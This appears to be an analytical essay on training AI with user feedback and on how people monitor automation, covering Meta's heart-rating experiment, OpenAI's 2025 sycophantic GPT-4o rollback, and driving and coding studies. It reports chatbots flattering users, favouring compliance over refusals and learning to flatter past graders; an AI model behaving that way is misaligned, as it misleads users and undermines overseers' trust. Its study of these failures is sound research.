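Answers stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When a user was having a bad day, for example, the baseline and a higher-scoring version both offered to talk about it. The baseline then asked what was on the user's mind, while the higher-scoring version ended with encouragement and a list of resources. Users tend to give hearts when a conversation is ending, so Meta's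 chatbot learned to ask too few questions and to add the needless farewells. Cursor's Composer, by contrast, had learned to ask too many questions because asking them helped it avoid a penalty.

Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding a predicted heart only when the answer also scores well for helpfulness. This would still allow "bye" at the end of a conversation, but not in reply to a greeting.

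### Why good refusals score badly

A user who asks for something dangerous is unlikely to give a heart to a chatbot that refuses. The log then looks the same as after a useless answer, so the reward model learned to give low scores to refusals, including appropriate ones.

The team tried to remove such cases from the training data with a small safety classifier, but this barely reduced the bias. They decided against heavier filtering, which might have introduced new biases, and relied on the separate safety reward to teach the chatbot when to refuse.

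The safety reward applied only to prompts written to provoke harmful answers, while predicted hearts applied only to prompts from ordinary users. If an ordinary user's message called for a refusal, the reward still favoured compliance, so refusing depended on the chatbot carrying over what it had learned from the safety prompts. This may explain the small rise in unsafe answers, although the experiment did not test it.

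### Users or annotators?

Han and colleagues' main argument for training on users' reactions is that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, so a model trained on annotators' choices learns what researchers think people want. Those guidelines may leave out goals and values that millions of real users have.

This is a good reason to listen to users, but those who give hearts are not a fair sample of them either. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the heart model, used alone, would give too much weight to a positive tone. Even in their aggressive version, the two rewards based on annotators' judgements together had more than three times the weight of the hearts.

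They also tested whether a yes-or-no rating can replace the comparisons that annotators usually make between two answers. They took a public dataset of such comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. The resulting reward model was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs. But the researchers chose at random which answers to keep, and every remaining answer had a label. The test therefore supports the yes-or-no format but doesn't address the problem of users who rate only some answers.

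Another team at Meta favored relying on annotators. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several of users' reactions, including a thumbs-up and whether the user would reply within ten minutes, and concluded that these predictions were "unsuitable for direct optimization" through reinforcement learning.

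Some of the reasons Nie and colleagues give concern timing. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but rewarded the final answer, so the prediction favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to leave ratings at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. The team compares this with the problem OpenAI had with ChatGPT.

A reward model could also predict users' reactions accurately without measuring the quality of an answer. The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between, for example, romantic role-play and image requests, so the model could base its predictions on the type of conversation. It could also rely on how happy the user had seemed before the answer.

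The team's main reward instead comes from trained annotators, who choose the more engaging of two answers. The model writes several answers to a user's message, reward models score them, and the model is trained to imitate the best one if its score is high enough. Predicted thumbs-ups have a smaller role, helping to rank these answers. A flattering answer can still win, but the chatbot is no longer rewarded for every increase in the predicted number of thumbs-ups.

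Annotators' judgements also have drawbacks. In one of the team's tests, a reward model matched a single annotator's choice only about 60% of the time, but matched about 71% of the choices on which three annotators were unanimous. Reward models predicted annotators' choices in later batches of live conversations with only 50% to 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Training on each new batch raised this to between 63% and 67%. Annotators' judgements must therefore be constantly renewed, which removes some of their advantage over users' reactions.

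A reward model based on annotators' judgments can also steer training in the wrong direction. A reward model trained on user conversations preferred version 12's answers to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations preferred them only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day A/B test of version 12, people who used the characters used them 2.9% less. The team now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning, because it thinks such a large gain probably comes from errors in the reward model.

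Nie and colleagues still optimise for what users like. They judge each version by how regularly and how much people use it, and their best versions raised regularity by up to 8.8% and amount of use by up to 19.4%. Users' behaviour therefore influences which version Meta keeps, even though clicks have little direct influence on training.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

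OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory and included more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

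Harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose, for example, that the primary reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9.

| Weight on ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 35% | 0.72 | 0.705 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each shift five percentage points of weight towards the ratings, either would pass a test alone, because the frank answer still scores higher when ratings carry 35% of the weight. Together they raise that share to 40%, and the flattering answer then scores higher.

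Accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. In its fuller explanation, the company named several causes and said only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

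Neither of OpenAI's posts gives results for the same update trained without the new reward. The thumbs data probably contributed, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

### The testers' doubts

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it each day. However, OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

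Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company had a more specific warning than its post suggests. In both accounts, managers gave more weight to the favourable user data and released the update.

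Users soon complained publicly about ChatGPT's absurd flattery. When one user jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and feedback, then changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and that the company kept it because an older one would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates.

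OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to expert testers and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first post, it had said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback.

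### How approval hid the fault

Meta's experiment is much better evidence about cause than OpenAI's update. Random assignment made the three groups of users comparable, and the chatbots differed only in the weight on hearts, so the 28% increase almost certainly came from that weight. OpenAI changed several things at once, and its explanation relies on its own judgement about which changes mattered. But the update shows how training on ratings can go wrong, even after the usual checks, in a product that 500 million people use each week.

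In both cases, users' feedback favoured the worse model. If Meta had looked only at hearts, it would have chosen the aggressive version. That version's faults showed up in the helpfulness score, which was based on annotators' judgements, and when researchers read the conversations. OpenAI's expert testers gave a similar warning, but the company overruled them. The statistical corrections for users who don't give ratings would not have solved this problem, because people may prefer flattery even when everyone gives a rating.

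Later feedback helped reveal the fault in ChatGPT, but it differed from the approval measured in the A/B tests. A compliment can be pleasant in a single answer but irritating or ridiculous when the chatbot gives it to everyone. Users could compare examples on social media and explain what bothered them, which a thumbs-down doesn't allow. This may explain why the complaints came so quickly after release, although OpenAI has not published the ratings that would test it.

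Public complaints are also a poor way to detect harm to people who enjoy the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The conversations were not limited to the version that OpenAI withdrew, and the cases do not establish that training on ratings caused the harm, but they suggest the kind of harm an average rating can miss. In a sample of conversations after August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. Even if an update seriously harmed all of these users, the average result of an A/B test would hardly change. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot learned to treat vulnerable people differently even when they were only 2% of users.

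### Lab practice since the rollback

OpenAI made reducing sycophancy part of training for GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI graded the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model.

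A model trained on such grades can learn to flatter in ways the grader misses, so a low score on a similar test is weak evidence that it flatters less. Measurements from real conversations are more convincing. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with GPT-4o. The card does not give the underlying rates, so readers cannot tell how much flattery remained.

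OpenAI still used users' choices to train the router that chose which of several GPT-5 models should answer a message. The router trained continuously on signals that included which answers users preferred, when they switched models, and measured correctness. The correctness signal should limit the rewards for answers that are merely pleasant.

OpenAI also tried to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, an area where it had admitted gaps in its May 2025 post. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced undesirable answers by 65% to 80%.

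Commercial pressure still favoured what users liked. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with people. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company can therefore give ratings less weight in training and still make its product more flattering through what it chooses to release.

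In 2026, Nie and colleagues gave an unusually explicit account of what a large company does with ratings. OpenAI commits more generally, in its public description of how its models should behave (the Model Spec), to optimising answers for users' benefit and not for revenue. This still allows training on ratings, since a company may regard a thumbs-up as a sign of benefit.

OpenAI's recent safety reports also use users' corrections to find cases for testing, rather than as rewards. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) both include a test of performance on user-flagged cases in their sections on false statements. Both reports also test the models in simulated conversations about mental health. The Astra report has no separate heading for sycophancy in its sections on health, false statements and alignment, although the mental health tests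 may catch some sycophantic behaviour.

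## Laboratory and test-track experiments on people who monitor automation

ChatGPT's users had read the flattering responses they rewarded. Drivers and programmers have a further problem, because they have to notice a fault before they can correct it, and most of the time there isn't one.

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that people are badly suited to monitoring automated systems. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where engineers had automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

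Taking over from automation is also hard. Manual skill fades without practice, so the operator is rusty when the plant is behaving strangely and takes more skill than usual to run. She also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to take over at once has no time for that. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

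Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions in detail and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. A programmer who has an AI assistant write code in a language she barely knows is in the same position, so a logged acceptance shows only that the code looked fine to her.

Bainbridge relied mostly on reasoning and examples from industry. Measurements of how many failures people miss came about ten years later.

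### Missed failures in a flight simulation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people monitor a system less well because it usually works, an effect researchers call automation complacency. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design in detail. Twenty-four adults worked on a simple flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks and supervised software that monitored four gauges.

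When a pointer drifted out of place, the software normally showed a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. All the participants knew the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For some participants, the software caught the same number in each block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between the two. The groups did about equally well in the first block, but in all eleven later blocks, people caught more of the faults the software missed when its reliability varied. Over the whole experiment, the groups with varying reliability caught an average of about four fifths of these faults, compared with about a third in the groups with constant reliability.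 The groups had been equally good when they did the task by hand.

For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. The people who were used to constant reliability improved but did not catch up.

People monitored the software that caught 87.5% of faults no worse than the software that caught 56.25%. The experiment is good evidence that people relax when a system behaves predictably, but not that they relax more as the system gets better. The small groups could have hidden a modest difference, and even the better software missed two faults every ten minutes, far more than a driver would tolerate.

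When the gauges were the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Complacency in this experiment came from having something else to do, which programmers always have and drivers are not supposed to. But these sessions lasted only 30 minutes, with a fault about every 40 seconds, so they barely tested the long, uneventful monitoring that worried Bainbridge. When people spent 40 minutes watching for hazards in a simulated car with partial automation, they detected fewer as the drive went on.

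### Following wrong advice

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and compared complacency with automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's advice instead of one's own judgement. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People may do nothing because the system raised no alarm, or they may follow wrong advice.

In a 1999 flight simulation by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people with an automated aid missed about 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, while people without one missed about 3%. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, people followed it about two thirds of the time, even though accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

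In driving, complacency might mean looking at a phone while the car drifts out of its lane. Automation bias might mean seeing the drift and assuming the car has a reason for it. The log looks the same in both cases, but a warning to watch the road could prevent only the first. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two problems overlap, because people who follow bad advice have often failed to look at the contrary evidence or take it in.

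According to their review, practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias. Complacency and bias affected experts as well as beginners, and working in a team did not prevent the bias. But Manzey and two colleagues found in 2008 that people who had seen a decision aid fail during training checked it more thoroughly afterwards, although some still followed its wrong advice. Skitka's team found in 2000 that people made fewer errors if they thought they would have to justify their accuracy or their overall performance. Those participants knew they would be questioned the same day, whereas drivers are held accountable only if they crash, which is rare.

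### Does more automation make failures worse?

Many researchers expect more automation to improve performance while it works and worsen performance when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis that three of them published with another colleague in 2014, which covered 18 experiments. The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment by how much they automated and calculated the correlation, from −1 to +1, between those ranks and people's results.

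| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The damage seemed greatest when a system went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Driver-assistance systems and coding agents both choose actions, so their users would be at greater risk if this pattern holds. But only six experiments covered that change, and fewer still measured what happened after a breakdown. The method also used only the order of the results and whether differences were statistically significant, so it indicates the direction of an effect but gives little information about its size.

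Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that most of the evidence came from students doing simple laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used other participants. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance on the main task after a breakdown, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

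The same critics then analysed an experiment with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports that the crews' awareness of the situation rose with more automation, and that they handled failures no worse.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulator study had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant stuck, but the automation, which guided crews through a procedure, kept working. More capable automation might well help people deal with a stuck valve. They also pointed out that the crews reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased, and that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a difference.

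The point about the valve is strong, but it only removes a piece of contrary evidence. Experiments on professionals are still missing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for complex work. The meta-analysis is also only indirect evidence about corrections. Its breakdown measure shows how well people did a job by hand after the automation stopped, but a driver or programmer usually has to notice that a system is wrong while it is still running.

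### Rare faults are easier to miss

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rayed luggage. The rarer the tools were, the larger the share the volunteers missed. Researchers call this the prevalence effect. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Images containing a tool | Tools missed | Missed tools per 1,000 images |
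|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

If people miss AI errors the way they missed the tools, users will catch a smaller share of errors as systems improve. But the number of missed tools still fell, because tools became rarer faster than the miss rate rose. A prevalence effect of this size would therefore make corrections a worse measure of quality without making the better system more dangerous.

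Extreme rarity may be different. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analyzed a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. It found that detection fell with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The miss rate was about nine times as high for items that were at least six times rarer, so greater rarity could reduce the total number of misses only slightly or not at all. However, the rare and common items were different objects, and some may have been harder to see.

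Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested whether drivers miss more hazards when hazards are rare. Sixteen licensed drivers watched dashboard-camera clips, each a third of a second long, and pressed a key to report whether they had seen a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. Their miss rate was more than twice as high when 4% of the clips contained a hazard as when 50% did. The pattern was the same when people could change their answers, so hasty key presses were not the cause.

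The drivers had become more reluctant to report a hazard. A driver with the same reluctance on the road will miss more real errors but also make fewer needless takeovers. Fewer needless takeovers are a third reason interventions may fall as a system improves, along with fewer system errors and more missed ones.

The effect in these clips depended on telling people after each one whether they had been right. Without such feedback, people sometimes do the reverse and broaden their definition of the target. Kosovicheva and colleagues cite an experiment in which people began to call ambiguous purplish patches blue as blue patches became rare. Nobody tells chatbot users whether a thumbs-down was justified, so they may start to mark down trivial mistakes as serious ones become rare. The share of thumbs-down would then stay level while the chatbot improved. Applying the coloured-patch result to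 chatbots is speculative, but a change in prevalence could bias ratings in either direction.

However, the prevalence effect can occur without feedback, as Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) found in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare.

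Mind-wandering was not randomly assigned, so something else, such as tiredness, could have caused both the wandering and the misses. But if Dewis and colleagues are right, simply asking a bored user to be more suspicious will not make her catch more errors.

### Crashing with eyes on the obstacle

A driver can also see a problem and fail to act. Trent Victor and colleagues showed this in 2018 with 106 drivers in three experiments on a test track. For 30 minutes, the drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle that the automation would not avoid, either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

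Victor and colleagues had explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. The researchers concluded that these drivers had expected the car to deal with it.

In a 2021 paper on 76 drivers in the same kind of trial, Linda Pipkorn, Victor and two colleagues found that only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how they responded. Drivers who crashed reacted later at every stage, and some never put their hands on the wheel.

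The 28% is not an estimate of how often drivers would crash on a road. People on a test track may intervene more slowly because they assume the researchers would not let them come to harm. They also had only half an hour to learn to trust the car, while an owner may have had a year. The experiments are better evidence that watching and intervening are separate steps, and that a camera can confirm that a driver is watching but not that the driver is ready to intervene.

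When drivers wait for the car to recover, they also spoil training data like that of Ren and colleagues, in which the early seconds of a slowly developing error count as good driving.

Evidence from other driving experiments is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Distraction may explain some of the disagreement. The 2014 review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* found that drivers who were also doing something else were less aware of the situation under automation than in manual driving. That agrees with the flight simulation, in which monitoring got worse only when other tasks competed for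 attention.

### Programmers and errors in AI-written code

In the best-known experiment on the security of AI-assisted code, published in 2023, Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, such as encrypting text. Those who could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code than those who could not, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into their instructions produced fewer vulnerabilities.

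Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues reported a milder result the same year. They had 58 students write a program in C, and those with an AI assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate at most about 10% higher than those without one. Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the models were far weaker than today's. In both, the researchers also judged the finished programs, which may have been insecure because the assistant made many errors or because the person caught few.

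In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had people insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so that they knew where the errors were and could measure how many reviewers caught. Models trained to criticise code caught more of the bugs than contractors paid to review it. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human annotators had rated as flawless. Those annotators' whole job was to judge answers, so a programmer who glances at a suggestion between other tasks is unlikely to do better.

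An automated reviewer does not necessarily make people more thorough. Rosalia Tufano and colleagues recorded 29 experts reviewing programs, some starting from a review written by a language model. Those who had the automated review concentrated on the lines it mentioned and searched less elsewhere. They found more minor problems than people working alone, but did not find a greater number of serious ones, and they saved no time. This resembles the errors of omission in Skitka's flight simulation, where people missed events that the aid had not announced.

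Anthropic's test of permission prompts is the largest of the newer experiments. Testers rejected fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early in it, as expected from research on vigilance.

Relying on AI may also weaken the skill that reviewers need. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the programmers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding bugs. This supports Bainbridge's concern, although she worried about experienced operators losing a skill, while these programmers had not yet acquired it. The study covered only one session, so it cannot show whether the AI users would have caught up.

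### Warnings and instructions

In Victor's test-track experiment, telling drivers to pay attention changed where they looked and where they put their hands. This helps, because a driver who is reading a message can't react to an obstacle. But some drivers still saw the obstacle, waited, and crashed.

Similar measures have mostly failed in visual search. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts to stop people from missing rare targets. People did not search more thoroughly when an eye tracker showed them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. When made to wait before answering, they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Filming them improved their detection overall, but the gap between rare and common targets remained. Kosovicheva and colleagues explained the prevalence effect to drivers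 before showing them the road clips, and the drivers still missed more hazards when hazards were rare.

### Varied reliability and planted failures

The 1993 experiment suggests a stranger remedy, making the system less predictable. People whose software alternated between catching 14 and 9 faults monitored it much better than people whose software always caught 14. But no company would sell a car designed to drive badly in alternate ten-minute periods, even if that kept its owner alert. Bainbridge had already warned against raising the failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because people made all the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

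Planted failures are safer if the person only has to find them and they cannot do any damage. At airports, software already adds the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns immediately whether she caught it.

Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and after each of these they told people whether they had found it. In this condition, people found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms. The extra displays raised the share containing a T from 10% to 25%, and a later experiment suggested that the improvement came more from Ts seeming more common than from the feedback.

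False alarms may be a problem in other settings. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce the prevalence effect. Only a burst of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also made people report more targets that were not there. A similar effect in users would add more corrections of good outputs to the training data.

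A more serious limit is that people improved mainly at finding the kind of target the researchers had planted. When people searched for both Ts and Os and most of the planted targets were Ts, they improved mostly at finding Ts. Eye tracking showed that their gaze went more readily to shapes resembling the planted ones, but that they did not inspect more of the display. A company that planted missing password checks in its assistant's code would probably teach programmers to find missing password checks, but it would help them less with errors that nobody at the company had thought of.

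A company could also plant errors to estimate what share of errors its users catch, which it cannot calculate from a log of corrections alone. The estimate would hold only for errors like the planted ones. The maker of a code editor could do this if it removed the planted errors before anyone ran the code and kept users' reactions to them out of the training data. A carmaker could do it in a simulator but not on a public road.

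### Giving people part of the work

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The evidence for this is fairly good, though it comes from the same flight simulation. In 1996, Parasuraman and two colleagues gave the gauges back to participants for ten minutes during a long stretch of automation. These participants had been missing most of the software's failures, and they caught significantly more after the software resumed.

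Switching a task back and forth between a person and software also seems to do little harm. Parasuraman and colleagues had 18 young adults do a task themselves, hand it to software and take it back at ten-minute intervals, while they kept doing two other tasks by hand. Automating one task improved performance on some of the others, and people were not measurably worse at the automated task when they took it back. But while a task was automated, they noticed only 25% to 50% of the small irregularities the researchers built into it.

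Victor and colleagues recommend that cars that depend on a driver should make the driver share control all the time, so that she never mistakes the car for one that drives itself. This is a reasonable response to the crashes in their study, and it agrees with the meta-analysis, in which people coped better with automation failures when they had been choosing the actions themselves. The crashes show what can go wrong when the car does nearly everything, but they don't establish that a particular form of shared steering would prevent it.

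Shared control would also change what the log contains. When the driver and the car steer together, there may be no clear moment when the driver takes over. She may just grip the wheel a little more firmly in a bend. Engineers would get many more small adjustments and would find it harder to tell which were corrections.

Companies can also have another machine do the monitoring, as Anthropic did with its automated check on commands. Bainbridge thought that an automatic alarm had to watch for unlikely faults, but she pointed out that somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails.

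### From short sessions to months of use

Most of these experiments used students or online volunteers for an hour or two. Inexperience does not explain the results, because Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in professionals too, and other researchers have found the prevalence effect in radiologists and airport screeners. The nuclear crews show that well-trained experts do not always behave as laboratory models predict.

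The frequency of failures is a greater obstacle to applying these results outside the laboratory. Researchers need many failures to calculate a detection rate, so the flight simulation's software missed either two or seven faults every ten minutes, depending on how reliable it was set to be. If a car made one dangerous error in 50 hours of driving, an experiment with two-hour sessions would need 25 drivers to observe a single error on average. People miss problems more often when the problems are rare (the prevalence effect), so they would probably do worse at such rates than they do in the laboratory.

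Test-track experiments avoid this problem by staging one failure per driver, but they can measure only the response to a first failure. An owner who uses a system every day sees many small mistakes and may learn that it brakes late for cyclists or misreads a certain junction. She could become better than a volunteer at predicting those errors but worse at noticing a new one.

Drivers also have more reason to pay attention than laboratory volunteers, who lose nothing by missing a T, because missing an obstacle could kill them. That should make real users more careful, but they are also distracted by messages, deadlines and children in the back seat, while researchers remove most distractions from the laboratory except those they choose.

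Trust and skill also take months to change. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to a more or less reliable system and followed them for that long, so they can't show how often a driver in her second year with the same car catches its errors.

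## Observation of drivers on public roads

Researchers have to observe people in ordinary traffic to see how they supervise a car over months. Carmakers, volunteers and universities have recorded millions of miles of such driving. Their records cover long uneventful drives as well as real danger, but the drivers chose when to switch the system on, and errors that nobody noticed are mostly missing.

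### Who counts disengagements

The most familiar statistic is miles driven per disengagement. Tesla has the largest record, from its owners' cars, but keeps it private. In 2024 the company announced improvements in miles between disengagements, including a fourfold one, but never gave the number of miles. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data* criticizes this omission. Tesla also states in its European safety file that disengagement rates have fallen, but the study in the file that it cites as evidence covers only driver fatigue.

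Some Tesla owners publish data on the FSD Community Tracker, a website where volunteers log their drives with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and report which disengagements were critical. Until 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars with paid drivers at the wheel to report disengagements to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The requirement did not cover Tesla's customers, because FSD is a driver-assistance system. Tesla has counted takeovers by its own trained drivers on fixed routes in six European cities.

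| Record | Who drives | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's fleet data | Owners | Unpublished |
| FSD Community Tracker | Volunteer owners | Disengagements the volunteer reports |
| California until 2026 | Paid test drivers | Any end of automated mode, including precautions |
| Tesla's European routes | Tesla's trained drivers | Takeovers during predefined manoeuvres |

If a driver switches the system off to park outside her house, it would count as a disengagement under California's old rules and as a non-critical one in the tracker, but it would be left out of Tesla's European tests unless it happened during one of the chosen manoeuvres. Drivers' instructions also affect the count. A test driver who must take over at the first doubt will produce more disengagements than an owner who waits to see what the car does. Tesla trains its European drivers to use the system with as little human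 input as possible, which should produce fewer.

California has dropped the old measure. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. The state adopted new regulations on April 28, 2026, according to Reuters' *California adopts new rules* (2026). Under these, companies report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a system failure, which the DMV defines as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies must also report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

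The new measure no longer makes a company look worse for having cautious test drivers. But it may leave out some important errors. If a car misjudges a cyclist's speed while all its sensors and computers are working, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned.

### What happens around a takeover

Even a detailed log needs a lot of sorting before it can serve as a record of corrections. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* draws on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, with video and data on the pedals, steering and surrounding traffic. The researchers removed cases in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, and cases they could not interpret, which left 6,206 takeovers, or 38%.

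A company that treated all 16,446 as complaints about the software would therefore penalise it for many planned turns. But some of the discarded cases may be useful. A driver who takes over because the system cannot stop for a red light has corrected for a real limitation.

In takeovers that involved braking or steering, 65.6% of drivers began to act before the system disengaged. Engineers who attribute everything before the disengagement to the software will often credit it with the start of the driver's takeover.

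The seconds after a disengagement are also a poor example of good driving. The team examined 2,031 cases in which the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision at current speeds was lower in the five seconds after the disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the disengagement. The drivers didn't necessarily make things worse, since a gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect.

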